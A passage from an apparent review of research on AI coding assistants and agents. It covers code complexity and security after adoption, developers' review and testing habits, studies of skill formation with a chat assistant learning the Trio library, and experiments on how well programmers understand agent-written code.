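The extra complexity considerably reduces the number of lines a project adds, but it can't explain why Cursor's benefit disappeared after two months. In the same model, adopting Cursor multiplies the lines added by 2.84 if complexity stays the same. With the extra complexity, a project should still add about 2.84 × 0.78 ≈ 2.2 times as many lines as before. Complexity would have to rise to more than four times its original level to cancel the gain.

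He and colleagues think many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and used it less. Output stayed higher in months when someone edited the Cursor settings, which fits this explanation. But anyone who edits a settings file is working on the project that month, so the comparison favours active months. The 401 projects in the study of agents also kept adding more code despite a similar rise in complexity. If complexity eventually slows such projects below their original pace, six months was too short to show it.

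There are two further reasons for caution. First, a team may add fewer lines because it has begun to tidy its code, which is useful work. Second, cognitive complexity is a score devised for code that people write and read. He and colleagues leave open whether it is a fair measure of AI-generated code, since some of that code may look tangled but be easy to check automatically. If agents make most of the later changes, the time a person needs to understand the code may matter less, though someone still has to understand it when an agent gets stuck.

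### Changes in developers' habits

Code can become more complex without developers becoming careless. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, looked for signs of automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine's work less once people trust it. The study used eleven measures of coding effort, testing and review to follow 669 developers in 103 projects before and after their project adopted agents. Another 228 developers, from projects without agents, were the comparison group.

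Adopting agents made descriptions of pull requests 76.8% longer, which was the only large change. All three measures of testing improved slightly, and coding effort stayed stable. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in projects without agents, which suggests that agents were not the cause.

These findings are good evidence that developers don't stop making an effort as soon as they start using an agent. The longer descriptions are weaker evidence of effort than they seem, because agents usually write such text, and a reviewer may learn no more from a long description than from a short one. AI may also have contributed to the change in reviews, since developers in the comparison group could still have used autocomplete or a chat assistant, and a general spread of AI tools would affect both groups. Awan's comparison shows only that adopting agents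 in a particular project did not account for the more permissive reviews there.

Awan's study and the one by Agarwal and colleagues both used AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests, and their results are compatible. A team can write more tests while its code becomes more complicated, because tests check what a program does, not how easy it is to change. The firms that Chen and Stratton studied had longer reviews and more requests for changes after they adopted agents, so reviews in companies may follow a different pattern.

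### Security after autocomplete

Up to 2023, the best-known evidence on security came from early Copilot and from Codex, an OpenAI model that preceded the agent of the same name. Researchers showed that these tools could suggest code with security holes, but disagreed about the effect on finished programs. He and colleagues describe mixed results from experiments on whether people wrote more or less secure code with AI. Those autocomplete tools couldn't search the rest of the project for a similar weakness, run a scanner or test a repair, so their error rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

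Newer tests include security as part of ordinary programming work. Cognition added security-patching tasks to FrontierCode 2.0, which gives more weight to thoroughness than the previous version did. Thoroughness matters in these tasks because a small oversight can leave software vulnerable. An agent repairing a bookings search, for example, might block an attack through the main search box but leave the same weakness in the advanced search. The published score combines security tasks with all the others, so a model that scores 49.1% overall may do much better or worse on security.

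Agents can also find vulnerabilities that people missed. During one of Cognition's automated checks, an agent discovered a vulnerability in code that an open-source project had already accepted. A person confirmed it, and Cognition told the maintainers. But an agent that can find vulnerabilities in existing code may still introduce them when it writes new code.

SonarQube's warnings are also a poor measure of security, because they cover reliability and ease of maintenance as well, and some are false alarms. A 30% rise in warnings therefore doesn't mean 30% more security holes. A lower rate of holes per line doesn't necessarily mean fewer holes either. If an agent introduces half as many holes per thousand lines as a person would, but the team adds three times as many lines, the program gets 1.5 times as many new holes. None of these measures shows whether teams with current agents release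 safer software than teams without them.

### Faults of the model and faults of haste

Maintainers in METR's study rejected some patches because they broke other code. An agent had written those patches alone, so hurried programmers were not to blame. The FrontierCode results also came from models working alone. Together, the two sets of results show that models make some mistakes even when nobody rushes them. A programmer with enough time could still have caught many of those mistakes before a maintainer saw them.

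The extra warnings and complexity in projects that adopted Cursor could be due to either the model or haste. To separate the two, He and colleagues compared projects with a similar amount of code and a similar recent history. In this comparison, Cursor projects had no more warnings than the others, so most of the extra warnings were what one would expect of any project that had grown so quickly. Complexity was still 9% higher with Cursor, which He and colleagues take as strong evidence that the generated code itself was more complex than code written by people.

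The 9% could overstate or understate the model's share, however. Some of it may be due to haste, since a programmer in a hurry may accept the first working version when the model would have written a simpler one on request. But if a model writes 200 lines where 120 would do, the comparison counts the extra 80 as growth of the project, although the model caused them.

Writing code faster doesn't necessarily cause more failures. The company whose developers doubled their merged pull requests did not reverse a larger share of its changes. However, teams rarely reverse a working change just because it is hard to read.

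If the problem is mainly volume, a better model may make it worse by producing even more code. He and his colleagues recommend requiring more tests as the code grows, and setting aside time to simplify it when its complexity passes a limit. Both depend on people who understand the code well enough to judge it. If instead the model keeps making the same mistake, a clearer instruction or a newer model may be enough. For example, when an agent fails to infer a project's naming rules from neighbouring files, a line in the settings file might prevent most of the errors.

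## What programmers learn when an assistant helps with unfamiliar code

Programmers need knowledge to judge an assistant's code, and they have usually gained it by writing code themselves. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how using an assistant from the start affects that knowledge. Developers who learned an unfamiliar library with a chat assistant scored about a quarter lower on a quiz straight afterwards than developers without one, and they weren't significantly faster. Those who used the assistant to understand the code as well as to produce it did about as well as the group without AI. But they had chosen to work that way, so this approach may not explain their scores.

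### From a first attempt to a skill

A library is a collection of ready-made code that programmers call from their own programs. The trial used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow. If the travel app asks five ferry companies for their timetables and each takes two seconds to reply, asking them one after another takes ten seconds, while asking all five at once takes about two.

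Suppose the app's programmer has never used Trio. They write `start_soon(fetch())` to begin a request, and Python stops with an error. To fix it, they have to work out that the brackets after `fetch` call the function immediately and pass Trio the result, whereas Trio needs the function itself, and then change the line to `start_soon(fetch)`. When they need a similar line the next day, they try to recall the rule, and recalling it usually strengthens the memory more than rereading it would. If an assistant writes the correct line, the request works the first time and the programmer has no error to explain.

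### Good practice sessions and lasting ability

Psychologists distinguish between how well people do during practice and what they can do later. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support long-term retention and use in new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or right afterwards.

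Their review describes experiments in which performance during practice didn't reflect how much was learned. In 1930, rats wandered through a maze for ten days without a reward and seemed to learn little. When the experimenters put food at the end on the eleventh day, the rats' errors soon fell to about the level of rats that had found food there all along. Conversely, repeating the same exercise many times in a row usually improves performance during the session, but spreading the practice out usually leads to better retention. British postal workers who had to type newly introduced postcodes learned the keystrokes better when their practice was more spread out.

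According to Soderstrom and Bjork, the conditions that cause the most errors during practice often teach the most. Not every error is useful, since a beginner may not understand the error message. But people tend to judge how much they have learned by how smoothly practice went, and an assistant makes practice very smooth. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. For those who asked for help, predictions based on their assisted scores overestimated how well they would do after the AI was removed.

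### When studying finished code helps

Research on worked examples, which are problems presented with their solutions, also gives good theoretical reason to think that an assistant's code could help people learn. Working memory is limited, and beginners who have to invent a solution may use most of it searching for the next step. Studying a finished solution lets them concentrate on why each step works. *Example-Based Learning in Software Engineering Education* (2025), a review of teaching studies, cites research in which examples prepared students for new problems better than problem-solving did, with less time and effort. In a study of database teaching, examples that contained errors worked better still, apparently because students had to think harder about them.

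The benefit depends on what the learner does with the example. *Why and How to Implement Worked Examples in Upper Division Theoretical Physics* (2023) notes that people who study examples for longer and explain them more actively to themselves do better, but that most explain them only superficially or not at all. It therefore recommends that teachers require explanations and set a similar problem afterwards.

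An assistant's code normally comes with no such requirement, but some students do treat it as a worked example. In interviews and surveys for *LLMs Integration in Software Engineering Team Projects* (2024), they described asking for line-by-line explanations and remembering solutions they had seen. One said that you need to understand generated code before you can use it, but you can use code without understanding it if it works as soon as you paste it in. On this theory, programmers could learn very different amounts from the same code.

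### Fifty-two developers and two Trio tasks

Shen and Tamkin did their research at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and so had no obvious reason to want an unfavourable result. They recruited 52 developers through a crowdwork platform and paid each $150. All had more than a year's experience with Python, wrote it at least weekly, had tried AI assistants and had never used Trio. Anthropic describes them in its summary as mostly junior, but 29 had at least seven years of coding experience and only four had three years or less.

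After a warm-up exercise without AI, the developers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then to retrieve a set of records and handle any that were missing. Everyone had instructions with examples and could search the web. Half the developers, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It had access to their code and could produce a complete, correct answer to either task. The researchers told everyone that a quiz would follow, but also told them to work as fast as they could.

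The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points and covered seven concepts from the two tasks. Participants had to predict what a piece of code would do, find the fault in a broken program, and answer conceptual questions, such as what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks fails. They did not have to write code and could not use AI.

Four pilot studies had shown how hard such a trial is to run. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings. In the last pilot, which had 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster but scored much lower on the quiz. The recordings showed people without AI struggling with ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so the researchers added syntax hints for the main trial,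 and most of the time saving disappeared. The pilot was small, but much of its time saving may have come from help with half-remembered syntax.

### Seventeen points, or fifteen

In Anthropic's summary, the developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's d, p = 0.01). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of the developers without AI scored above the AI group's average.

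The paper and Anthropic's summary both describe the AI group's score as 17% lower, a figure many people have repeated, but the difference is 17 percentage points. The AI group scored 50% and the group without AI scored 67%, so the AI group's score was about 25% lower. The paper also reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is a slightly smaller gap of 15.4 percentage points, and a chart description in Anthropic's summary puts the group without AI at about 65%. On either set of figures, the AI group's score was roughly a quarter lower.

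The uncertainty from the small sample matters more than this discrepancy. The assistant almost certainly lowered scores on this quiz, but the 95% interval for the drop, calculated from the paper's effect size and group sizes, runs from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the group without AI about 25, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.391). The averages may understate the saving a little, because four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

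The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI had more practice with errors. The median developer encountered three errors without AI and one with it, and ten of the 12 people who encountered none had the assistant. Many errors were mistyped names, but the group without AI also encountered more errors specific to Trio, such as the one in `start_soon(fetch())`. Those are hard to fix without learning something the quiz tested. The explanation is plausible, though the analysis of question types was not planned in advance, and the trial varied access to the assistant, not the number of errors.

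### Six ways of using the assistant

Some developers who used the assistant learned much more than others. Shen and Tamkin watched the available screen recordings, noted every request and error, and sorted the developers into six patterns.

| Pattern | What the developers did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Asked only for code and used it as the answer | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
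| Progressive AI reliance | Asked one or two questions, then left the coding to the assistant | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Generation then comprehension | Got code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
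| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The groups add up to 24 people, not 26. One recording was missing, and the paper doesn't account for the other person.

The 12 developers in the first three patterns averaged 33% on the quiz, and the 12 in the other three averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The higher scorers took no longer, averaging about 23 minutes compared with 24. Delegation was the fastest pattern, but repeated debugging was by far the slowest and had the lowest score.

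Some developers asked the assistant for explanations and still scored poorly. Of the 25 developers with recordings, 21 asked for an explanation at least once and the other four asked only for code, so those in the progressive and debugging patterns must have asked for explanations too. Developers in the progressive pattern stopped asking and had the assistant write the rest. Shen and Tamkin attribute this group's low scores largely to the concepts in the second task.

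The learning theory suggests why continued questions might help. One developer asked, "can trio.sleep use partial seconds?" To ask that, a person has to read the code closely enough to notice what they don't know, and the answer connects a particular line to a general rule. Those who asked only about concepts had to write the code themselves, so they had to recall the rule, try to apply it and deal with some errors. The two people who got the code first used it as a worked example and explained it to themselves with the assistant's help. Asking "Does that look right?" takes less thought, and the programmer can act on the answer without knowing what was wrong.

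The same reasoning explains a weakness in the theory that programmers learn from errors. In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the blogger jenniferplusplus points out that the developers who debugged with AI spent the longest on the tasks and met many errors, yet had the lowest scores. They may have learned little because the assistant explained and fixed the errors for them. The developers who asked only about concepts also met many errors, but resolved them on their own.

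Nine developers typed out the assistant's code by hand and nine pasted it, and their scores were similar. Typing took longer, but a person can copy a line letter by letter without working out what it does.

### Why the patterns can't settle the cause

The researchers assigned the assistant at random, but the developers chose how to use it. Of the 52 developers, 38 had used asyncio, Python's standard library for asynchronous programming. Someone who knew it well could have asked a precise question about Trio and would probably have scored well even without an answer. Someone who was lost might have kept asking for fixes because they didn't know what else to ask. In both cases, earlier knowledge would explain both how they used the assistant and how they scored.

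Prior knowledge seems to affect how people use these tools. *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities* (2025) observed 24 undergraduates using ChatGPT or conventional online resources for programming. The beginners relied heavily on complete solutions from ChatGPT, while the more experienced students used it selectively.

Shen and Tamkin also called a pattern high-scoring if its average was at least 65%. Sorting small groups by their scores makes the high- and low-scoring patterns look further apart than they would probably be in a new sample. The 86% comes from two people. Anthropic says in its own summary that the analysis doesn't establish a causal link between the patterns and learning.

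Randomly assigning people to different ways of using the assistant would give better evidence, and other researchers have tried it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found six experiments, mostly outside programming, that steered some learners towards more active use of the same tool, for example by withholding answers. Later test scores rose in four of them. This makes it likely that how people use an assistant affects what they learn, but not that it explains the whole difference between 33% and 69%.

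### Learning less from each task

A programmer who learns less from each task could still learn more overall by doing more tasks. Goedecke makes this argument in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, using the example of someone who learns 75% as much per task. That person would need to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount (1 / 0.75 = 1.33). In Shen and Tamkin's trial, cutting the time from 25 minutes to 23 would allow only about 9% more tasks.

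Goedecke objects that the average includes people who spent their time retyping code, and that the other AI users were about 25% faster. That speedup would nearly offset the lower quiz scores. But the developers who didn't retype code may have been faster anyway, and leaving out half of one group undoes the randomization. The comparison also treats the whole quiz score as new learning, when some of it reflects what the developer already knew, so the loss of new knowledge was probably more than a quarter.

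Other research gives some support to the trade-off between breadth and depth. In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) found no overall effect of language models on learning in two laboratory experiments. In exploratory analysis, students who had the model generate solutions got through more topics but understood each one less well. Those who asked for explanations understood each topic better but didn't cover more topics. Having the model generate solutions might suit a programmer who needs only a rough idea of many libraries.

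### Hurried work in a bare editor

According to jenniferplusplus, the trial's main flaw is that it compared people who had tools with people who had almost none. The developers worked in a website designed for job interviews, apparently without the automatic code completion of a normal editor. Those without AI had to remember more syntax under the same time limit, which probably made the work more stressful. On this view, the trial can't show whether AI harms learning.

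That conclusion goes too far. Access to the assistant was assigned at random, so the assistant did lower scores under these conditions. Poor tools would seem more likely to hold back the group without the assistant, yet that group scored higher. But an ordinary editor would have prevented some of the errors that group may have learned from, which might have narrowed the gap.

The participants' haste is a more serious limit. They received a flat fee, were told to work quickly and probably didn't plan to use Trio again. One wrote afterwards that they had wanted to understand Trio much better than they let themselves in the time, and another said the assistant had made them lazy. Programmers who had to maintain the code for the next year might ask more questions, though those on a tight deadline might behave much as these participants did.

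The developers took the quiz within minutes of finishing the tasks, so by Soderstrom and Bjork's definition it measured performance rather than learning. The gap in scores might have grown or shrunk over the following weeks. The quiz also tested whether developers understood code they had just produced, not whether they could use Trio for something new. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge most of these limits, and also note that they studied a single library for about an hour.

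Using an older assistant probably affected the quiz scores less than it affected the time saved. GPT-4o could already solve both tasks, so a stronger model would mostly have saved time on the few occasions when GPT-4o made mistakes. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of learning with agents, which require less participation, and *(Im)Paired Programming* found that agents reduced people's understanding of their code.

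### A second test after 48 hours

The closest thing to a replication comes from the University of New South Wales. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave 59 computer science undergraduates 30 minutes for three short exercises in C, and analysed the results of 55. One group could use ChatGPT, and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off. Afterwards the students answered ten open questions about the exercises without seeing their code, then answered the same questions again online two days later.

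| Measure | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their own code, straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their own code, after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |
| Average time on the exercises | 16.4 min | 24.1 min |

The students with ChatGPT wrote better code but remembered less about it. The effect was about as large as in Shen and Tamkin's trial. The ChatGPT group still remembered less two days later, when 41% of them could not recall any line they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. The ChatGPT group credited themselves with 45% of the code, while the other group claimed 81%.

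The small drop over two days is weak evidence about normal forgetting, because the first quiz gave everyone practice in retrieving the answers and the second used the same questions. The students with ChatGPT had also spent about a third less time on the exercises, which may explain part of the difference in recall. Shen and Tamkin's groups spent similar amounts of time, so time is unlikely to explain much of their result. Many of Bergh and colleagues' questions were about details of the particular exercises, so a student could do badly on them and still have learned some C.

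Bergh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with beginners in Python that had a different outcome. AI clearly improved the beginners' code but made no significant difference to how much they retained, either immediately afterward or a week later.

### Trials that found no loss, or a gain

In longer studies of programming students, the average effect of AI assistance on learning is close to zero. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* combined ten studies with 1,069 participants, in which students learned with or without AI and then took an exam. It measured effects with Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. When students could not use AI in the exam, the average effect was −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.24. When the AI group kept its assistant for the exam, the effect was 0.76, but this mostly reflects what students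 can do with an assistant rather than what they have learned.

A loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found is therefore not typical of programming courses, although results varied widely between studies. Students on a course have weeks to practise and an exam to prepare for, so they have the time and a reason to learn anything they missed by using an assistant. Six of the ten studies were not true experiments, so they are weaker evidence.

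Outside programming, Contractor and Reyes found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. All the students then took a test without AI, and those who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who hadn't. Some students broke the rules during that test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could account for about a fifth of the gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

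In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues (2026) report randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Participants did better while they had AI, but after losing it they did worse than people who had not had it, and were more likely to give up. If the same happens in programming, an assistant could make people less willing to struggle with an error, which is the kind of practice that Shen and Tamkin think their AI group missed.

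Differences in instructions and incentives may explain why Contractor and Reyes found a gain and Shen and Tamkin a loss. Contractor and Reyes told their students to learn about the topic and gave them a lottery ticket for every correct test answer. Of the students with access to AI, 56% had it explain concepts, which was the most common use. Shen and Tamkin told their developers to finish quickly and paid them the same whatever they scored. The subjects also differ. An essay on gene editing can still be good if it contains a small misunderstanding, but one wrong bracket can stop a program from running. A trial could separate these explanations by giving programmers the same Trio tasks and paying half of them for speed and half for their score on a later test.

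## Whether programmers understand code written by an agent

A programmer can be very skilled and still not understand a particular program. Skill carries over to new tasks, whereas comprehension is the ability to recall, explain and predict the behaviour of one piece of code. Someone with twenty years of experience will not understand a travel app's code until they have read it. A beginner who wrote the app's date check line by line may understand that function completely. In two experiments from 2026, people who had an AI write code knew less about it afterwards than people who did more of the writing themselves. In one of the experiments, the people who had used the AI still understood that code much better than code they had never seen.

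### Why comprehension matters

Suppose an agent adds refunds to the travel app. A colleague reviewing the change asks why it rounds amounts down. A month later, a traveller receives the same refund twice, and someone has to find the code that sent the second payment. Then the company decides to allow partial refunds, so a programmer has to find all the code that works only for full refunds. An agent can help with all three jobs, but a programmer who doesn't understand the code can't easily tell whether the agent is right.

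Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes a student team that built a product quickly over one semester and got stuck in week eight, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. This is one teacher's account of one team, so it can't show how common the problem is.

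### A game built with an agent or a limited chatbot

For *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Players place two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board and win by filling a row or column. The researchers first gave the students a short quiz on web programming, then randomly assigned each of them one of two assistants, both based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

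The first was an agent that edited the students' files and displayed each change for them to accept or reject. The second was a chatbot that couldn't see their files. Its instructions allowed only syntax help and generic snippets of up to five lines, so the students had to write the code themselves or adapt the snippets.

After at most 50 minutes, the students answered 12 questions about their own code. They could see only the snippets of it that some questions included. They then had 20 minutes to extend the game with a second way of winning (occupying all four corners), colours for the two players' symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the limited chatbot for this extension. The researchers had not told the students about the questions or the extension beforehand.

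The agent group finished the first version sooner and met more of its requirements, but did much worse on the questions.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

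A simple average of the four rows gives about 67% for the agent group and 84% for the chatbot group. Cohen's d for overall comprehension was above 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the quiz in the Trio trial.

The widest gap is partly a difference in memory, because the two snippets did the same thing and a student could understand the program perfectly without remembering which version it used. The gap on questions about a function's purpose is more worrying, because someone who doesn't know what a function is for will struggle to repair it. The groups did equally well on questions about the effects of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that agent users understood how the page behaved but not the code behind it. The scores were well below the maximum, so if the questions were too easy, it was probably because students could answer many of them from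 general knowledge of web pages.

### Why the lead in the extension reverses

The agent group did slightly better on the extension. In a model that allows for the quiz scores, their lead was 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 16 points behind to 24 ahead. The model divides this lead into three parts:

17.7 (better first version) − 20.4 (lower comprehension) + 6.5 (everything else) = 3.8.

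The agent users started with a better game, while some chatbot users had to start from an incomplete one. A corner rule is easier to add to a board that already records moves. The better first version accounts for 17.7 points in the agent group's favor. Controlling for first-task success removes those points and reverses the group's lead, leaving it about 14 points behind.

The 3.8-point estimate, which is indistinguishable from zero, applies when programmers have a fixed amount of time and must then continue with whatever code exists when it runs out. At work, however, people usually have to finish the first version before anyone extends it, so the head start would shrink and the loss of comprehension would matter more.

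The 14-point figure is also less reliable than a plain comparison of the two groups. A student who got as far with the limited chatbot as others did with an agent was probably already a stronger programmer, and a 12-question quiz can only partly correct for that. The researchers randomized the tool but not how well each student understood the code, so their model can't be used to prove that low comprehension caused the 20-point loss.

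### Habits, ability and preference

In the agent group, 79% of prompts copied requirements from the assignment, and 25 of the 27 agent users wrote at least one such prompt. Those 25 averaged 65% on the questions, while the nine who sometimes translated a requirement into technical terms, for example by naming the page element to change, averaged 74%. The six who asked the agent to explain the code scored lowest, at 64%. This seems to conflict with the Trio trial, where some of the best scorers asked for explanations, but six people is a small sample, and they may have asked because they were already confused.

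Students also differed in how they reviewed the agent's changes. Seven accepted changes file by file at least once, and they averaged 78%. Six sometimes sent their next prompt without reviewing the last change, which automatically accepted that change, and they averaged 62%. But the first group had also done better on the opening quiz, scoring 71% to the second group's 60%. The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for quiz scores, though they call the analysis exploratory. Even the students who reviewed file by file scored below the chatbot group's average.

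Prior ability predicted comprehension in both groups, but it predicted success on the first version only in the chatbot group, because nearly everyone with an agent did well. A teacher or employer who looked only at the finished game would therefore have had trouble telling strong programmers from weak ones in the agent group.

The students' ratings of their own understanding matched their scores reasonably well, and agent users reported understanding their code less. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. One wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." When asked about future tasks, students in the chatbot group rated their preference for being able to switch between the agent and the chatbot at 4.1 out of 5, for an agent at 3.9, for the chatbot at 2.7 and for no AI at 1.9. These preferences are sensible for a one-off extra-credit assignment, since nobody would have to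 maintain the game.

### Weak points in the design

Both groups had AI, so the study compares having an agent write the code with writing most of it oneself, rather than AI with no AI. The researchers chose the limited chatbot partly because a ban on AI is hard to enforce, as it was in the pilots for the Trio trial. Unlike an ordinary chat assistant, the chatbot would not write the whole function on request, so the gap between an agent and an ordinary chat assistant may be smaller than the one the study found.

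GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. Agent users in the study needed about six prompts to build the game, but a current agent could probably build it from one. With fewer corrections to make, people would have less reason to look at the code and might understand even less of it, though a newer model might also write clearer code.

Another model, GPT-5.2, helped to write the questions. The researchers found very few errors in them, and two students who hadn't seen the code did no better than chance on a sample. The questions about equivalent snippets may still have been unfair. Chatbot users had to distinguish code they had largely written themselves from a model's variation on it, while agent users had to distinguish between two pieces of model-written code. That difference could explain part of the 37-point gap on those questions, but not the 23-point gap on questions about the code's purpose.

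The agent group also had more code to remember and had spent less time on it. Their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 in the chatbot group.

### Finding planted faults

A second experiment did include work without AI, and it tested a more practical ability, finding faults in code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, recruited students, academics and professional developers, 35 of whom completed the study. Each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat assistant, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three methods, such as a plus changed to a minus, and unexpectedly asked the participants to find them.

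| | Written by hand | Written with a chat assistant | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write the method | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

The assistant saved about ten minutes of writing but added half a minute of searching, so a programmer would have to search the same method about twenty times to lose the time saved. But participants also missed 20% of the faults in code written with the assistant, compared with 11.5% in their own code, and one missed fault in a refund system could take far more than ten minutes to deal with.

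After adjusting for task, order and experience, Oertel and colleagues estimate that people needed 22% less time per fault in code they had written by hand than in code from the assistant. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be tiny. Memory again accounted for part of the difference, since participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the assistant's code. People whose final code came mostly from the assistant, or who copied the task description into their prompts, were slower to find faults, as would be expected from the habits described in the game study.

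One participant described checking the assistant's code only until the tests passed and said, "That's a problem for my future self." Each task involved a single method, and the assistant was a chat tool with a fairly small model, so the drawbacks could be greater with an agent and a whole application.

### Understanding a larger program

Programmers who add a feature to an existing application need to understand the code around it. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, gave 15 graduate students an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. The students' code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with GitHub Copilot and 4.2 without it, but their comprehension of the application was about the same (48% with Copilot and 52% without). Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they started using Copilot. That should have raised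 their second comprehension score, and may have hidden a loss of comprehension caused by Copilot.

The students who understood the application best looked back at their code nearly five times as often as the others. As with the patterns in the Trio trial, this habit may be a cause or a result of better understanding.

Experienced developers with a newer agent varied even more. In *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026), ten professionals used Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to add features to an application of 67,000 lines, then explained what they had done. One passed 112 of 136 tests but scored zero out of 14 for understanding, and said, "I didn't really look at any files." Four others averaged about 105 tests passed and 10.8 for understanding. They spent only 1.5% of the session viewing source code and about a quarter of it watching the agent work, and they also tried out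 the application and ran tests themselves. The sample is too small to establish which habits help, but these four show that a programmer can delegate nearly all the writing and still explain the result.

### "Comprehension debt" and code that other people wrote

Practitioners call the problem "comprehension debt". In a widely cited March 2026 post, Addy Osmani defines it as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands (Osmani, *Comprehension Debt*, 2026). The term is modelled on "technical debt", the extra work that shortcuts in the code cause later. Storey prefers the term "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of shared understanding.

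Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources on the subject, mostly articles by practitioners. One claims that a ten-minute fix becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Such accounts explain why programmers worry, but they don't measure how often this happens. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that using AI a lot doesn't necessarily create much cognitive debt, because a programmer who delegates heavily can still test and explain the result.

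A common reply is that programmers have always worked with code they did not write. They use libraries they have never read, copy answers from websites and inherit programs from people who have left. Haldar argues in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* that nobody has ever understood everything, and that programmers need to understand only the layer that matters for the decision they are making. For example, almost nobody reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code.

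The reply is right that complete understanding is an unreasonable standard, and Storey accepts this, but thinks the gap in understanding can now grow faster and is harder to notice. The comparison with libraries and compilers is also weaker than it looks. A popular library has maintainers who understand it and thousands of users who report its faults, whereas refund code written by an agent may have one user and no one who understands it. Haldar concedes that agents still make mistakes that people have to catch, so in most cases programmers can't yet treat an agent's code like a compiler's output.

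Code written by an agent is more like code written by a colleague. In the experiment with planted faults, people understood code they had produced with an assistant much better than code that was new to them. But when a colleague writes a function by hand, at least one person on the team normally understands it well, whereas there may be no such person if an agent writes it and nobody reads it closely.

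Code written by agents is seldom hard to read. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) examined 591 pull requests by three agents and classed more than 90% of the Python constructs in them as basic, which is broadly similar to code written by people. Simple constructs can still add up to a confusing program, but programmers will usually know the language well enough to read an agent's change.

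An agent can also explain its code later, but people may read the explanation instead of the code. Some participants in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) did so, and one reported missing vital information that they would have found in the code.

Several of the practitioners whom Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed want programmers to explain a change before they merge it, including how it could fail and why they chose that approach. Others would adjust the requirement to the risk. A prototype the team will discard next week needs little explanation, while code that handles payments, logins or data deletion needs at least one person who understands it thoroughly.

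## What happens when the assistant is set up as a tutor

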